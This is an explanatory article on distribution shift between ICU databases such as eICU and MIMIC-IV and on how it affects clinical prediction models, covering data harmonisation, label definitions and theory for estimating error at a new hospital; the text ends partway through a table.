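# Distribution shift between intensive-care databases such as eICU and MIMIC-IV, and the safety of clinical prediction models

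## Intensive-care databases, prediction models and distribution shift

Clinical prediction models for intensive care use a patient's recorded measurements to estimate the risk of outcomes such as death, acute kidney injury or sepsis (organ failure triggered by an infection). Developers train a model on past records from one hospital or group of hospitals, and staff elsewhere may then want to use it. The two places usually differ in their patients, monitors and laboratory routines, and in how staff order tests and record results. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to. The source is the hospital or database that supplied the training data, and the target is the one where staff apply the model.

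Much of the research on this problem uses two American collections of deidentified patient records, MIMIC-IV and eICU. Researchers who complete a training course and sign a data agreement can download both. The two have no hospital in common, so a team can build a model on one and test it on the other.

### From measurements to an alert

Some models give a single estimate per patient, such as APACHE IV, which Pollard, Johnson and colleagues describe in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (2018). Care staff enter the first day's measurements, chronic illnesses, treatments and admission diagnosis, and a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability) returns the patient's chance of dying. Hospitals mainly use the totals of these predictions to compare their results with one another. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution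 Shift* (2026) uses the same task, predicting death in hospital from first-day data, on both eICU and MIMIC-IV.

Other models update their predictions during the stay. In *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) predicted death once, 24 hours into the stay, but predicted sepsis and kidney injury every hour, looking six hours ahead. Each hour, a sepsis model of this kind takes the latest heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and laboratory results, with any gaps filled by estimates, and calculates a risk, such as 20%. If the risk exceeds a threshold, a nurse or doctor gets an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also produces more false alerts.

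In *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019) built a system for a hospital in Bern. Every five minutes, it recalculates a patient's risk of circulatory failure in the next eight hours. To avoid exhausting staff with repeated alarms, it stays silent for 30 minutes after each one, unless the patient goes into failure and recovers in that time. In tests on past records, it warned of 90.0% of failures. Its inputs include how often staff measured a variable as well as the values they found. Measurement frequency helps the model in Bern, where doctors presumably order more lactate tests for patients who worry them, but it also makes the model depend on one hospital's testing habits.

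### The databases

MIMIC-IV comes from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which produces it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports 73,181 intensive-care stays by 50,920 patients between 2008 and 2019, with in-hospital mortality of 11.6% across the stays. Version 3.1, which runs to 2022, has 94,458 stays by 65,366 patients (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*), so the totals that studies report depend on the version they used. MIMIC-III, an older database from the same hospital, also appears often in this literature.

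eICU grew out of a telehealth service that the equipment maker Philips sells to hospitals, in which a remote team watches over intensive-care patients at many sites. Pollard and colleagues count 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients, in 335 units at 208 US hospitals, during 2014 and 2015. About 9% of the stays ended with death in hospital. Only 19 of the 208 are teaching hospitals, though these account for a quarter of the stays. Each hospital kept records in its own way, and 56 of them have no entries at all in the table of drug infusions. The eICU Collaborative Research Database's *Release notes* list version 2.0, from May 2018, as the current one, which means that a study published in 2026 still works with patients from more than ten years earlier. Later papers sometimes describe eICU differently: Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive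 Care with Anchor Regression*, give 207 hospitals and the years 2015 and 2016. The database's own paper is the better authority.

Researchers often use two European databases for comparison. AmsterdamUMCdb holds 23,106 admissions of 20,109 patients to a university hospital in Amsterdam between 2003 and 2016. HiRID comes from the Bern hospital where Hyland and colleagues worked. *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset* (Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) describes almost 34,000 admissions from January 2008 to June 2016, with most bedside readings stored every two minutes.

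Researchers who combine databases must first harmonise them by mapping their variables, units and time steps onto a common format. Mistakes at this step can look like differences in care. *ICare-DT* (2026) reports a value for arterial oxygen saturation in 1.2% of patient-hours in MIMIC-IV and 49.2% in eICU. Pollard and colleagues list eICU's "sao2" column as peripheral saturation, the reading from a clip on the finger, but "sao2" is the usual abbreviation for arterial saturation. Some of the gap may therefore come from peripheral readings that were mapped as arterial because of the column's name.

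### Three kinds of shift

Let X stand for a patient's inputs at a given hour, and let Y be 1 if sepsis follows within six hours and 0 if it does not. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. It splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) is the mix of patients and measurements. The sepsis model estimates P(Y|X), the risk among patients with given inputs.

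Covariate shift changes P(X) but leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. For example, the sepsis model might be trained on data from units with mostly medical patients and then used in one with mostly surgical patients. Real databases can differ this much. In the data of Rockenschaub and colleagues, surgical admissions make up 19% of eICU and 72% of AmsterdamUMCdb. If patients with identical inputs have the same risk in both places, only the patient mix has changed. The model may still perform poorly because its training data included few patients like those in the new unit.

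Label shift is easier to describe if the joint distribution is factored as P(Y) P(X|Y). The outcome becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but patients with the outcome look the same as before, and so do patients without it. For example, a unit might admit fewer infected patients but see the same kind of sepsis among those it does admit. By Bayes' rule, each patient's odds of sepsis are then multiplied by the new baseline odds divided by the old. If the rate falls from 10% to 5%, the baseline odds go from 1:9 to 1:19, and a patient whose risk was 20% at the source hospital has a risk of about 11% at the target, although the model still predicts 20%.

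Concept shift means that the same inputs carry a different risk at the target hospital, so P(Y|X) changes. Label shift also changes P(Y|X), but by one common factor that correcting the baseline rate can undo. Other changes can't be corrected so simply. Londschien and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. That effect should hold at any hospital, but the drugs' link with death is less dependable because it comes partly from doctors giving them to the sickest patients. At a hospital that starts them earlier, in milder cases, an infusion would be a weaker sign of danger. Rockenschaub and colleagues describe the same problem for sepsis. If local rules require a set of tests whenever staff suspect infection, a model may learn to rely on whether those tests were done, which makes it less accurate at a hospital with other rules.

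Moving a model between hospitals usually involves all three kinds of shift, and the data may not show which one dominates. In the study by Rockenschaub and colleagues, deaths in intensive care range from 5.5% of eligible stays in eICU to 15.8% in AmsterdamUMCdb. Sicker patients, different treatment or different recording could each produce this apparent label shift. A shift is harmful only if it makes predictions worse. If the sepsis model is equally accurate for medical and surgical patients, a change in their proportions may be benign.

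### Measuring how well a model works

The most common measure of a model's performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome. In the label-shift example, every prediction is too high, but the AUROC is unchanged because it depends only on the ranking, so reporting only the AUROC would not reveal the error.

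Two further measures depend on the threshold. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of patients with the outcome who trigger an alert. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of alerts that are for patients with the outcome. The table shows both measures for 1,000 patients, using invented figures. At the source hospital, 10% of patients develop sepsis, and the alert goes off for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it.

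| | Source hospital | Target A: sepsis half as common | Target B: model misses more cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| False alerts | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| All alerts | 170 | 135 | 140 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 30% | 36% |

At target A, positive predictive value falls by more than a third, even though the model distinguishes sick patients from well ones exactly as well as before. This is why Hyland and colleagues adjusted for the outcome rate before comparing precision when they tested their Bern model on MIMIC-III. Circulatory failure followed 3.1% of time points in Bern and 1.8% in Boston.

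When an outcome is this rare, a model with a good AUROC can still have low precision, meaning that only a small share of its alerts are correct. Hyland and colleagues compared their full model with a simple one that used only the latest value of three variables. The AUROCs seem close, at 0.940 for the full model and 0.883 for the simple one. But the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of precision across all levels of sensitivity, was 46.7% for the full model and 25.4% for the simple one.

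### How shift reaches patients

An ordinary prediction model has nothing to stop it from running on unfamiliar data. If a laboratory changes its units or staff stop recording a variable, the software can still fill in any missing values and return a risk that looks like any other. Detecting shift requires a separate check. *MLHOps* (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how to run machine learning in healthcare, lists drift detection as a separate component that raises an alert when potentially harmful changes appear. It adds that continuous performance checks are typically lacking where developers manage everything by hand.

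A decline in a model's performance can take time to detect because patient outcomes are known late. In MIMIC-IV, the average hospital stay of an intensive-care patient lasts 11 days, so a hospital may wait a week or more to learn whether a day-one prediction about death in hospital was correct, and it needs many such outcomes to distinguish a real decline from chance. Sepsis occurs sooner but is harder to confirm, because someone has to reconstruct its onset from test results and treatment records. Alerts also make performance harder to measure, because if a doctor acts on a correct warning and the patient stays well, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm.

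When the model misses a case, it produces no alert, so staff have nothing to question, and the patient may get antibiotics later than a working model would have allowed. A nurse who trusts the system may even take the absence of an alert as reassurance. False alerts are visible, but they take up staff's attention, and staff who get too many start to ignore the true ones too. Hyland and colleagues note that the ECRI Institute, a patient-safety organisation, ranked this problem, known as alarm fatigue, seventh among its top ten technology hazards.

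In the table, the total number of alerts drops from 170 to 135 at target A and to 140 at target B. A manager who saw only those totals could not tell a hospital with less sepsis from one where the model misses half the cases. Such failures have occurred in real hospitals, most prominently with a sepsis model from Epic, a US company that sells medical-record software.

### Why public databases stand in for hospitals

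Distribution shift is hard to study by following models in use at many hospitals, because records from live use rarely leave the institution. *Prospective and external evaluation of an AI model*, a study of a kidney-injury predictor, is typical. Its data from MIMIC-III, eICU and AmsterdamUMCdb are open to other researchers, but privacy and hospital rules prevent public release of the data from its own prospective trial. Public databases let anyone repeat an external validation, which tests a finished model on data from a hospital or database not used to build it. They also allow large comparisons across countries. An earlier kidney-injury study, *Continuous and early prediction of future moderate and severe Acute Kidney Injury*, combined the same three databases with records from 27 Italian centres.

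No doctor saw the model's alerts in such a test, so it can show that the model would have missed a case but not whether a nurse would have caught it anyway. Moving a model from eICU to MIMIC-IV also changes the hospital, the years, the software and the database format all at once, so the test can't show which change caused a drop in accuracy. A hospital about to install a model will face a different combination of changes, and the loss of accuracy there may be larger or smaller.

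Timing is a subtler weakness. Johnson and colleagues explain that each bedside entry in MIMIC-IV has two times, one for when the measurement applied and one for when staff validated it. A researcher who uses the first may give the model values that a live system would not yet have had. Dates also complicate testing a monitor, meaning a method that tracks incoming patients and raises an alarm when the data or the model's performance changes. To protect privacy, the MIMIC-IV team shifted each patient's dates by a different random amount and disclosed the true period only to within three years. Researchers therefore cannot recover from the public files the order in which patients arrived, which a monitor in a hospital would follow.

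## What comparisons of the records show about how the databases differ

The simplest way to study distribution shift is to compare the databases directly, without running a prediction model. Researchers compare how often staff recorded each measurement, how old the patients were and how many of them died. Differences arise from how hospitals collect data, which patients they admit, and how their staff test and treat those patients. These causes overlap. If MIMIC-IV has more lactate results than eICU, the Boston hospital may have had sicker patients, doctors who order more tests, or just a laboratory system that passed on every result. Londschien and colleagues, who pooled nine databases from three continents, list similar causes and add that database builders choose which patients to include. One of the nine, from Zigong in China, includes only patients with a suspected infection.

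### Monitors, charts and missing values

Bedside monitors measure heart rate continuously, but a database keeps only some of the readings. In *ricu*, Bennett, Plečko and colleagues (2023) counted how often five databases store the same measurement. The table gives the medians for four of the databases.

| | eICU | MIMIC-IV | AmsterdamUMCdb | HiRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, readings per hour | 12 | 1 | 60 | 30 |
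| Mean arterial pressure, readings per hour | 12 | 1 | 60 | 30 |
| Lactate, tests per day | 3.8 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Bilirubin, tests per day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The differences in the first two rows come mostly from software. eICU stores a summary of the monitor's signal for every five minutes, while vital signs in MIMIC-IV come from charting about once an hour (Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita, 2026, *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*). A ten-minute drop in blood pressure should show up in eICU but may be missing from MIMIC-IV, even though the monitor in Boston would have displayed it.

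Among patients who stayed at least 48 hours, Uddin and colleagues found a lactate result from those first 48 hours for 68% in MIMIC-IV and 36% in eICU. With so many patients untested, the median of 3.8 tests a day in the lactate row makes sense only if it excludes them. So the databases differed in the share of patients tested, but tested patients had the test about equally often in both.

Most studies group readings by hour, which hides part of the difference in how often vital signs are recorded, because an hour with one reading counts the same as an hour with twelve. *ICare-DT*, a study of a forecasting model trained on eICU, still found differences in hourly data. Heart rate was present 0.79 times as often in MIMIC-IV as in eICU, and mean arterial pressure from a cuff 0.62 times as often, but most laboratory values were present 1.4 to 4.4 times as often. A model trained on eICU and applied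 to MIMIC-IV therefore receives vital signs less often, and most laboratory values more often, than it did in training.

The widest gap is in arterial oxygen saturation, which is present in 1.2% of patient-hours in MIMIC-IV and 49.2% in eICU. According to the methods section of *ICare-DT*, the variable holds different things in the two databases. In MIMIC-IV it contains only results from blood drawn from an artery, while in eICU it mixes those results with automatic readings from the bedside monitor. The monitor produces a reading every few minutes for almost anyone connected to it, whereas staff usually take arterial blood because they are worried about a patient's breathing or want to check a ventilator setting. A saturation value is therefore routine in eICU, but in MIMIC-IV it is rare and its presence suggests a sicker patient. The researchers left the variable unchanged but dropped it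 as a forecasting target in MIMIC-IV, where no test setting had more than ten training stays with enough values.

Other variables are missing for whole stays. In the same comparison of 48-hour stays, Uddin and colleagues found that the INR, a measure of blood clotting, was recorded for 92% of patients in MIMIC-IV and 50% in eICU. Troponin, a marker of heart damage, was recorded for 24% and 5%, and the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside rating of consciousness, for 99% and 65%. The gap in coma ratings probably reflects differences in charting more than differences between patients, because the rating needs no laboratory, only someone to examine the patient and record the score.

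Whether a value counts as missing can also depend on which table the researcher uses. Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, took vital signs from the tables of monitor readings and had to estimate a temperature for 91.7% of their eICU patients. Uddin and colleagues used the nurses' charting, which stores each temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and they do not list temperature among the poorly covered variables. Most of the missing temperatures were probably in a table that Yu and colleagues did not use.

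Data are often missing within a single database too. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) converts five databases to one hourly format with 94 variables. Even in the most complete database, four out of five of the slots that the paper's models try to forecast are empty. *Quality control, data cleaning, imputation* (2021) reports that for some variables in MIMIC-III, as many as 96% of patients have no value at all. For bedside charts, it plots the rates of missing data separately for the two charting systems that the Boston hospital used during the years the database covers.

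### Patients and death rates

*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of an early-warning study, contains the fullest comparison of patients. The table below gives the main rows of its cohort table.

| | eICU | MIMIC-IV | AmsterdamUMCdb | HiRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays included | 182,774 | 75,652 | 20,636 | 32,338 |
| Median age (years) | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
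| Women | 46% | 44% | 35% | 36% |
| Surgical admissions | 19% | 34% | 72% | not recorded |
| Median intensive-care stay (hours) | 42 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Death in intensive care | 5.5% | 7.3% | 15.8% | 8.2% |
| Acute kidney injury | 37.9% | 41.7% | 18.6% | 23.2% |
| Sepsis | 4.7% | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.6% |

The median age is the same in all the databases, but death rates differ almost threefold. The death rates exclude some of the stays counted in the first row. The team's model predicts death from the first 24 hours of data, so they left out every stay that ended within 30 hours, whether the patient died or went home. This removed 31% of the stays in MIMIC-IV, 38% in eICU, 49% in AmsterdamUMCdb and 60% in HiRID. Many of those patients had presumably recovered quickly, so leaving them out makes the remaining group look sicker.

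The 30-hour rule changes the order of the databases. In the table, HiRID has a higher death rate than MIMIC-IV, at 8.2% against 7.3%. As a share of all the stays in the first row, the same deaths come to 3.4% for HiRID and 5.0% for MIMIC-IV. These are not full death rates, because they leave out the earliest deaths. AmsterdamUMCdb has the highest rate on either calculation, at 8.0% of all stays, so the rule does not fully explain its high mortality.

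Two other comparisons of eICU and MIMIC-IV also show that mortality rates depend on which patients and deaths are counted. Uddin and colleagues included each patient's first intensive-care stay if it lasted at least 48 hours, and counted deaths anywhere in the hospital after that point. Mortality was 13.4% in MIMIC-IV and 11.9% in eICU. They also report outcomes for the MIMIC-IV patients they excluded, and including those patients lowers the MIMIC-IV rate to about 11%. Yu and colleagues sampled 5,000 patients from each database without requiring a 48-hour stay, and found hospital mortality of 10.9% in MIMIC-IV and 9.2% in eICU. Their eICU patients were also slightly younger (63.2 years against 65.0), and fewer of them stayed longer than three days (25.6% against 32.0%). Mortality is lower in eICU in all three studies, so the direction of the difference is fairly secure, but its size is less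 certain because it ranges from 11% to 25% in relative terms.

Researchers also have to identify which patients died in intensive care, and the method depends on the database. Rockenschaub and colleagues used a status column in eICU and HiRID and the discharge destination in AmsterdamUMCdb. MIMIC-IV has a single flag for death anywhere in the hospital, so they checked whether the patient's last ward was an intensive-care unit. HiRID doesn't record the time of death, so they used the time of the last recorded heart rate or blood pressure.

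The kidney-injury rates are about twice as high in the American databases as in the European ones, but they are even harder to interpret. American patients stayed longer, which left more time for an injury to develop and for staff to notice it. The definition also relies partly on urine output per kilogram of body weight, and the team assumed 75 kg when the weight was missing.

### Who gets a bed and who gets a test

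Local policy determines which patients enter the data. *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke*, which uses MIMIC-IV, mentions that a protocol can send stroke patients to intensive care for observation after clot-dissolving treatment, even if they are doing well. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index*, a study of children in hospital, lists bed numbers, nursing capacity, the availability and training of doctors, and local protocols as reasons similar patients are treated in different places. A hospital with spare intensive-care beds can admit milder cases to the unit, which lowers the unit's death rate without any improvement in care.

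Discharge policy has a similar effect. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, a Dutch study, describes the pressure on hospitals to free beds as soon as it is safe, and the readmissions and deaths that can follow if they move patients too early. A patient who moves to an ordinary ward on the second day and dies there counts as a survivor in any study that counts only deaths in intensive care. Counting all hospital deaths would include this patient, but it can still miss deaths after discharge. According to the stroke study, patients who receive only comfort care may leave for a hospice, and the hospital then records a live discharge.

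Treatment and testing habits affect the measurements. The Bern model's use of measurement frequency suggests that an order for a test can help predict a patient's outcome even before the result comes back. Statisticians call it informative missingness when knowing which values are missing helps to predict the outcome.

In an invented example, doctors at the source hospital order lactate for 300 of every 1,000 patients. Of those 300, 60 die, and of the 700 untested patients, 28 die. A model whose only input is whether a patient was tested can separate patients with a 20% risk of death from those with a 4% risk. Suppose the target hospital has the same patients but tests lactate in all of them as part of a standard admission panel. The model then predicts a 20% risk for everyone, although only 8.8% die, and its AUROC falls from well above chance to 0.5. At a hospital that seldom measures lactate,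 the model instead underestimates the risk for very sick patients, predicting 4% because nobody ordered the test.

Real models have many other inputs, so the damage would be smaller, but common ways of preparing the data give them this information. Rockenschaub and colleagues filled gaps with the last known value and added a 0-or-1 indicator for whether each value was filled in. Londschien and colleagues included similar indicators. Uddin and colleagues also gave their simpler models the number of times staff measured each variable. Including indicators is reasonable because they usually improve accuracy at the source hospital.

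A side experiment in *ICare-DT* suggests that the timing of measurements alone can reveal where a record came from. The researchers replaced some of the values in real eICU records with artificial ones and trained a classifier to distinguish the artificial records from the real ones. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.963. They then copied the real timing, so that a new artificial value appeared only when the real one had changed and the gaps in the treatment data stayed where they were. The AUROC fell to 0.641, although they had not changed how they generated the values. The experiment used artificial data and only one database, so it does not measure the difference between two hospitals.

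### How the sepsis label changes between databases

Researchers also use orders and test results to define the outcomes that models try to predict. To identify sepsis under Sepsis-3, the 2016 international definition, they have to reconstruct both the infection and the organ dysfunction from the records.

Rockenschaub and colleagues define sepsis as organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. Suspected infection requires both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for microbes in blood or another body fluid. Staff must have requested the culture within 24 hours after starting antibiotics, or started antibiotics within 72 hours after requesting the culture. The antibiotics must continue for at least three days, which excludes most preventive courses. The time of suspicion is the start of antibiotics or the culture request, whichever came first. Organ dysfunction is a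 rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades the function of six organ systems, from its lowest value in the previous 24 hours. Sepsis begins at the first such rise between 48 hours before the time of suspicion and 24 hours after it.

This definition works in MIMIC-IV, but eICU and HiRID contain little or no culture data, so the team accepted antibiotics alone in those two databases. A patient who gets antibiotics for three days without a culture, and whose SOFA score rises at the right time, therefore counts as having sepsis in eICU but not in MIMIC-IV. *Spectral clustering of risk score trajectories stratifies sepsis patients by clinical outcome* instead identifies infections in eICU by diagnosis codes, which mark 41,368 of the 200,859 stays. *Early Fresh Frozen Plasma Transfusion*, a study based on MIMIC-III, excluded everyone recorded in the older charting system, where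 about one in seven patients lacked the data needed to establish suspected infection.

The SOFA score adds another problem because one of its six parts, the Glasgow Coma Scale, depends on nurses' charting. If the code treats a missing coma score as normal, a patient whose consciousness worsens will show no change unless a nurse charts it, so fewer patients will meet the sepsis definition where charting is poor. In eICU, 80 of the 208 hospitals had no sepsis cases under the definition used by Rockenschaub and colleagues, who excluded them. These hospitals treated intensive-care patients for up to two years and surely saw some sepsis, so the necessary records probably never reached the database.

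How researchers code a clinical definition can change their results even when they use the same database. Bennett and colleagues collected published figures for the share of MIMIC-III patients who meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, and found 11.3%, 23.9%, 25.4% and 49.1%. Some of the spread arises because the studies selected different patients, but Bennett and colleagues conclude that differences in coding must also contribute significantly.

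Sepsis rates in the cohort table are similar, between 4.2% and 6.6%, but this is weak evidence that the patients are alike, since the sepsis label has different meanings in MIMIC-IV and eICU. For a model, a change of label acts like concept shift, because two patients with identical measurements can be labelled differently only because their hospitals supplied different data tables. When a sepsis model loses accuracy between these databases, some of the loss may come from the label and would not occur at a hospital that defined sepsis as the source database did.

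### How harmonisation works and what it cannot repair

The R package ricu, which Bennett and colleagues wrote for five databases, is one of the most widely used harmonisation tools.

1. The user picks a "concept", such as heart rate, that has a unit and a plausible range (0 to 300 beats per minute in the published example).
2. A configuration file lists where each database keeps it. The example for MIMIC-III points to one table and two numeric codes.
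3. The software loads the matching rows, brings them to a common unit and removes values outside the range.
4. It groups the readings into time steps, typically of an hour, and takes the median within each step unless the user asks for something else. For insulin the user must ask for the sum, because the median would understate the total whenever a patient had several doses in one step.
5. Some concepts need further processing or combine several others, as the SOFA score does. For these, the package runs a short extra program.

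The package has 119 concepts. It saves each team from repeating the work and lets others see exactly which choices went into a variable. Later projects have extended the approach. Londschien and colleagues used an expanded version that covers nine databases, and *ICare-DT* relied on a separate tool called BlendedICU. *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)* proposes a shared format that hospitals can convert their own records into so they can take part in joint research.

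The two American databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, record similar information in different ways. *A Multidatabase ExTRaction PipEline (METRE) for Facile Cross Validation in Critical Care* (2023), which describes another such tool, notes that MIMIC-IV identifies measurements by number, while eICU usually uses a text label. MIMIC-IV contains diagnoses in both the ninth and tenth revisions of the international disease codes, and eICU only in the ninth. Units can vary even within one database. Uddin and colleagues found that some eICU hospitals reported C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, in milligrams per decilitre and others in milligrams per litre, a unit ten times smaller, so they converted each result separately.

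Careful mapping can fix units and names, but it cannot create information that a hospital never recorded. MIMIC-IV distinguishes 57 body sites for cultures and eICU only 20, so mapping cannot recover the finer categories for eICU. To match the hourly charting in MIMIC-IV, Uddin and colleagues kept only the first eICU reading in each hour, which made the counts comparable but discarded up to eleven of every twelve readings. They left out medications because they judged that the two databases' drug records could not be reconciled. Because of privacy rules, AmsterdamUMCdb gives age, weight and height only in bands, according to *ricu* (2021), a longer description of the package.

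Harmonisation can also make it harder to tell which patients had which tests. BlendedICU repeats the last value until a new one arrives, so its record of which values are present marks the hours in which a value was available rather than those in which staff measured one. *ICare-DT* recovered the actual measurement times from an earlier stage of the data. Without those times, two hospitals could appear to test equally often when one tests less and has its old results repeated. Even with the correct times, the records rarely include the doctor's reason for ordering a test, which is what makes the order informative.

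### From a difference in the records to an error by a model

A measured difference between databases does not show that a model will err. For example, a model that never uses troponin loses no accuracy when a hospital stops measuring it. Uddin and colleagues applied two kinds of model to the same harmonised eICU records. One kept much of its accuracy and the other lost a good deal more, so they concluded that the data alone could not explain the loss. They traced much of it to the second model's design, in which the input did not identify the variable each number belonged to. A redesigned version did far better on the same records.

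Similar records do not prove that a model developed on one database is safe to use on another. Comparisons of records describe the inputs, P(X), and the outcome rates, P(Y), separately. Two databases can match on both and still differ in P(Y|X), the risk that a model has to estimate. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* examines the relationships between inputs and outcomes in MIMIC-IV and a European university hospital, and finds them broadly consistent. The problems came from particular variables that the two hospitals collected differently. This suggests that data collection mattered more than biology, at least for these two hospitals. Finding those variables, however, required training models and examining what they had learned.

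## What theory says about errors at a new hospital

A hospital considering a model from elsewhere can run it on its own patients at once, but it will not know for days or weeks which predictions were right. In machine-learning terms, the source hospital's data are labelled, because they include each patient's outcome as well as the model's inputs, and the target hospital's data are unlabelled, because they include only the inputs. Two branches of theory start from these data. The aim of performance estimation is to work out how often an existing model errs at the target hospital, and the aim of domain adaptation is to build a model that will do well there.

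If the model predicts death, many hospitals could avoid the problem by testing it on last year's patients, whose outcomes they already have. The problem remains for patients now in the unit and for outcomes that are harder to establish, such as sepsis.

### A different death rate

A hypothetical model predicts death from one yes-or-no input, whether the patient's lactate is high, and raises an alert if it is. At the source hospital, it raises an alert for 80% of the patients who die (its sensitivity) and raises no alert for 80% of those who survive (its specificity). The example uses the death rates from Rockenschaub and colleagues, which are 5.5% in eICU and 15.8% in AmsterdamUMCdb.

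Under pure label shift, patients who die have the same distribution of characteristics at both hospitals, and so do survivors, so sensitivity and specificity stay at 80%. Of 1,000 patients at the source, 55 die. The model raises alerts for 44 of them and for 189 of the 945 survivors, so the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 44/233, or about 19%. Of 1,000 patients at the target, 158 die, and 126 of the roughly 295 alerts are correct, or about 43%. The share of wrong predictions is 20% at both hospitals because the model misclassifies a fifth of each group, whatever the group sizes. Clinicians at the target therefore have much more reason to act on an alert, but tracking only total error would not reveal this difference.

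If label shift holds, the hospital can estimate its death rate from the alerts alone. When a share p of patients will die, the expected alert rate is

alert rate = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

Solving for p gives (alert rate − 0.2) / 0.6, so an alert rate of 29.5% implies that 15.8% of patients will die. This is the idea behind black box shift estimation, which *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests for estimating the size of a label shift. Dividing by 0.6 magnifies chance variation, and with 1,000 patients the margin of error is nearly five percentage points either way. The method fails for a model that is no better than guessing, because its alert rate would be the same at any death rate.

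### A different mix of patients

Covariate shift needs another calculation, called importance weighting. Let e(x) be the model's error rate among source patients with inputs x, and let P_S(x) and P_T(x) be the shares of patients with those inputs at the source and the target. A model makes the same prediction for the same inputs anywhere. If those inputs also carry the same risk at both hospitals, e(x) applies at the target too, and the total error there is a sum over all possible inputs:

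target error = Σ P_T(x) e(x) = Σ P_S(x) × [P_T(x) / P_S(x)] × e(x)

The second form is an average over source patients, whose outcomes are known, with each patient weighted by the ratio P_T(x) / P_S(x), called the importance weight.

For example, a model might err on 10% of younger patients and 25% of older ones. At the source hospital, 70% of patients are younger and 30% are older, so the total error is 14.5%. At the target hospital, 40% are younger and 60% are older. Each younger source patient therefore gets a weight of 40/70, or 0.57, and each older one a weight of 60/30, or 2. Among 1,000 source patients, the model makes 70 errors in the younger group and 75 in the older group. After weighting, these count as 40 and 150, so the estimated error at the target hospital is 190 per 1,000 patients, or 19%.

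Real records have dozens of inputs, so researchers can't count the patients with each combination of values. Instead, they often train a second model to estimate the chance that a record came from the target hospital rather than the source. If each hospital supplies the same number of records and the model gives a source patient an 80% chance, that patient's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) used a refined version of this approach to estimate how a model trained at one eICU hospital would perform at three others with different patient populations.

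Ulichney and Coston also had to deal with missing outcomes in the source data. Their outcomes were laboratory findings, such as a raised troponin, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. Their method gives extra weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. It assumes that, among patients with the same recorded inputs, the decision to test was unrelated to the result. That is doubtful in intensive care, where doctors order tests partly because of things they see at the bedside and never enter in the database. With simulated outcomes, where the true error rate was known, their estimates had the least bias of the four methods they compared at the three hospitals. They could not measure bias with the real outcomes, because nobody knows what the missing tests would have found.

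Weighting also needs overlap, which means the source must include some patients of every kind found in the target. If only 3% of source patients were older, each of them would count 20 times, and by a standard approximation 1,000 patients would then provide about as much information as 82 unweighted ones. If none were older, no weight would help. Differences in record-keeping alone could prevent overlap between eICU and MIMIC-IV. eICU stores vital signs so much more often that a model given the number of readings could tell the two databases apart almost perfectly. Nearly every eICU record would then get a weight close to zero, and the estimate would depend on a handful of unusual records.

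### Why the inputs cannot settle the matter

Now suppose the target hospital's older patients come mostly from nursing homes. They are frailer than those at the source, but frailty is not among the model's inputs, so their records look the same. The model errs on 35% of them instead of 25%.

| | Younger patients | Older patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at source | 70% | 30% | 100% |
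| Share at target | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Error rate at source | 10% | 25% | 14.5% |
| Weighted estimate for target | 10% | 25% | 19% |
| True error rate at target | 10% | 35% | 25% |

Under this concept shift the true error is 25%, but the weighted estimate stays at 19%, because its weights depend only on the patients' ages and its error rates come from the source.

A second hospital could have the same age mix but no extra frailty, and there the true error really would be 19%. The model would receive the same inputs at both hospitals, so its predictions, alert rate and confidence scores would also be the same. Any method that estimates error without outcome data must therefore give both hospitals the same estimate, which will be wrong for at least one of them. Statisticians would say that the true error is non-identifiable from the inputs alone. Inputs from more patients would not help,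 because they would only give a more precise estimate of the input distribution, which is the same at both hospitals.

If nothing limits how the outcomes can change, the target error of a yes-or-no model could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If doctors were confident that the error rate in each age group was within ten percentage points of its source value, that range would narrow to between 9% and 29%.

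Even a hospital that expects one of the simple kinds of shift may be unable to tell which one it has. In the lactate example, the alert rate rose from 23.3% to 29.5%, and three explanations fit that rise equally well.

| Explanation | Death rate | Positive predictive value | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
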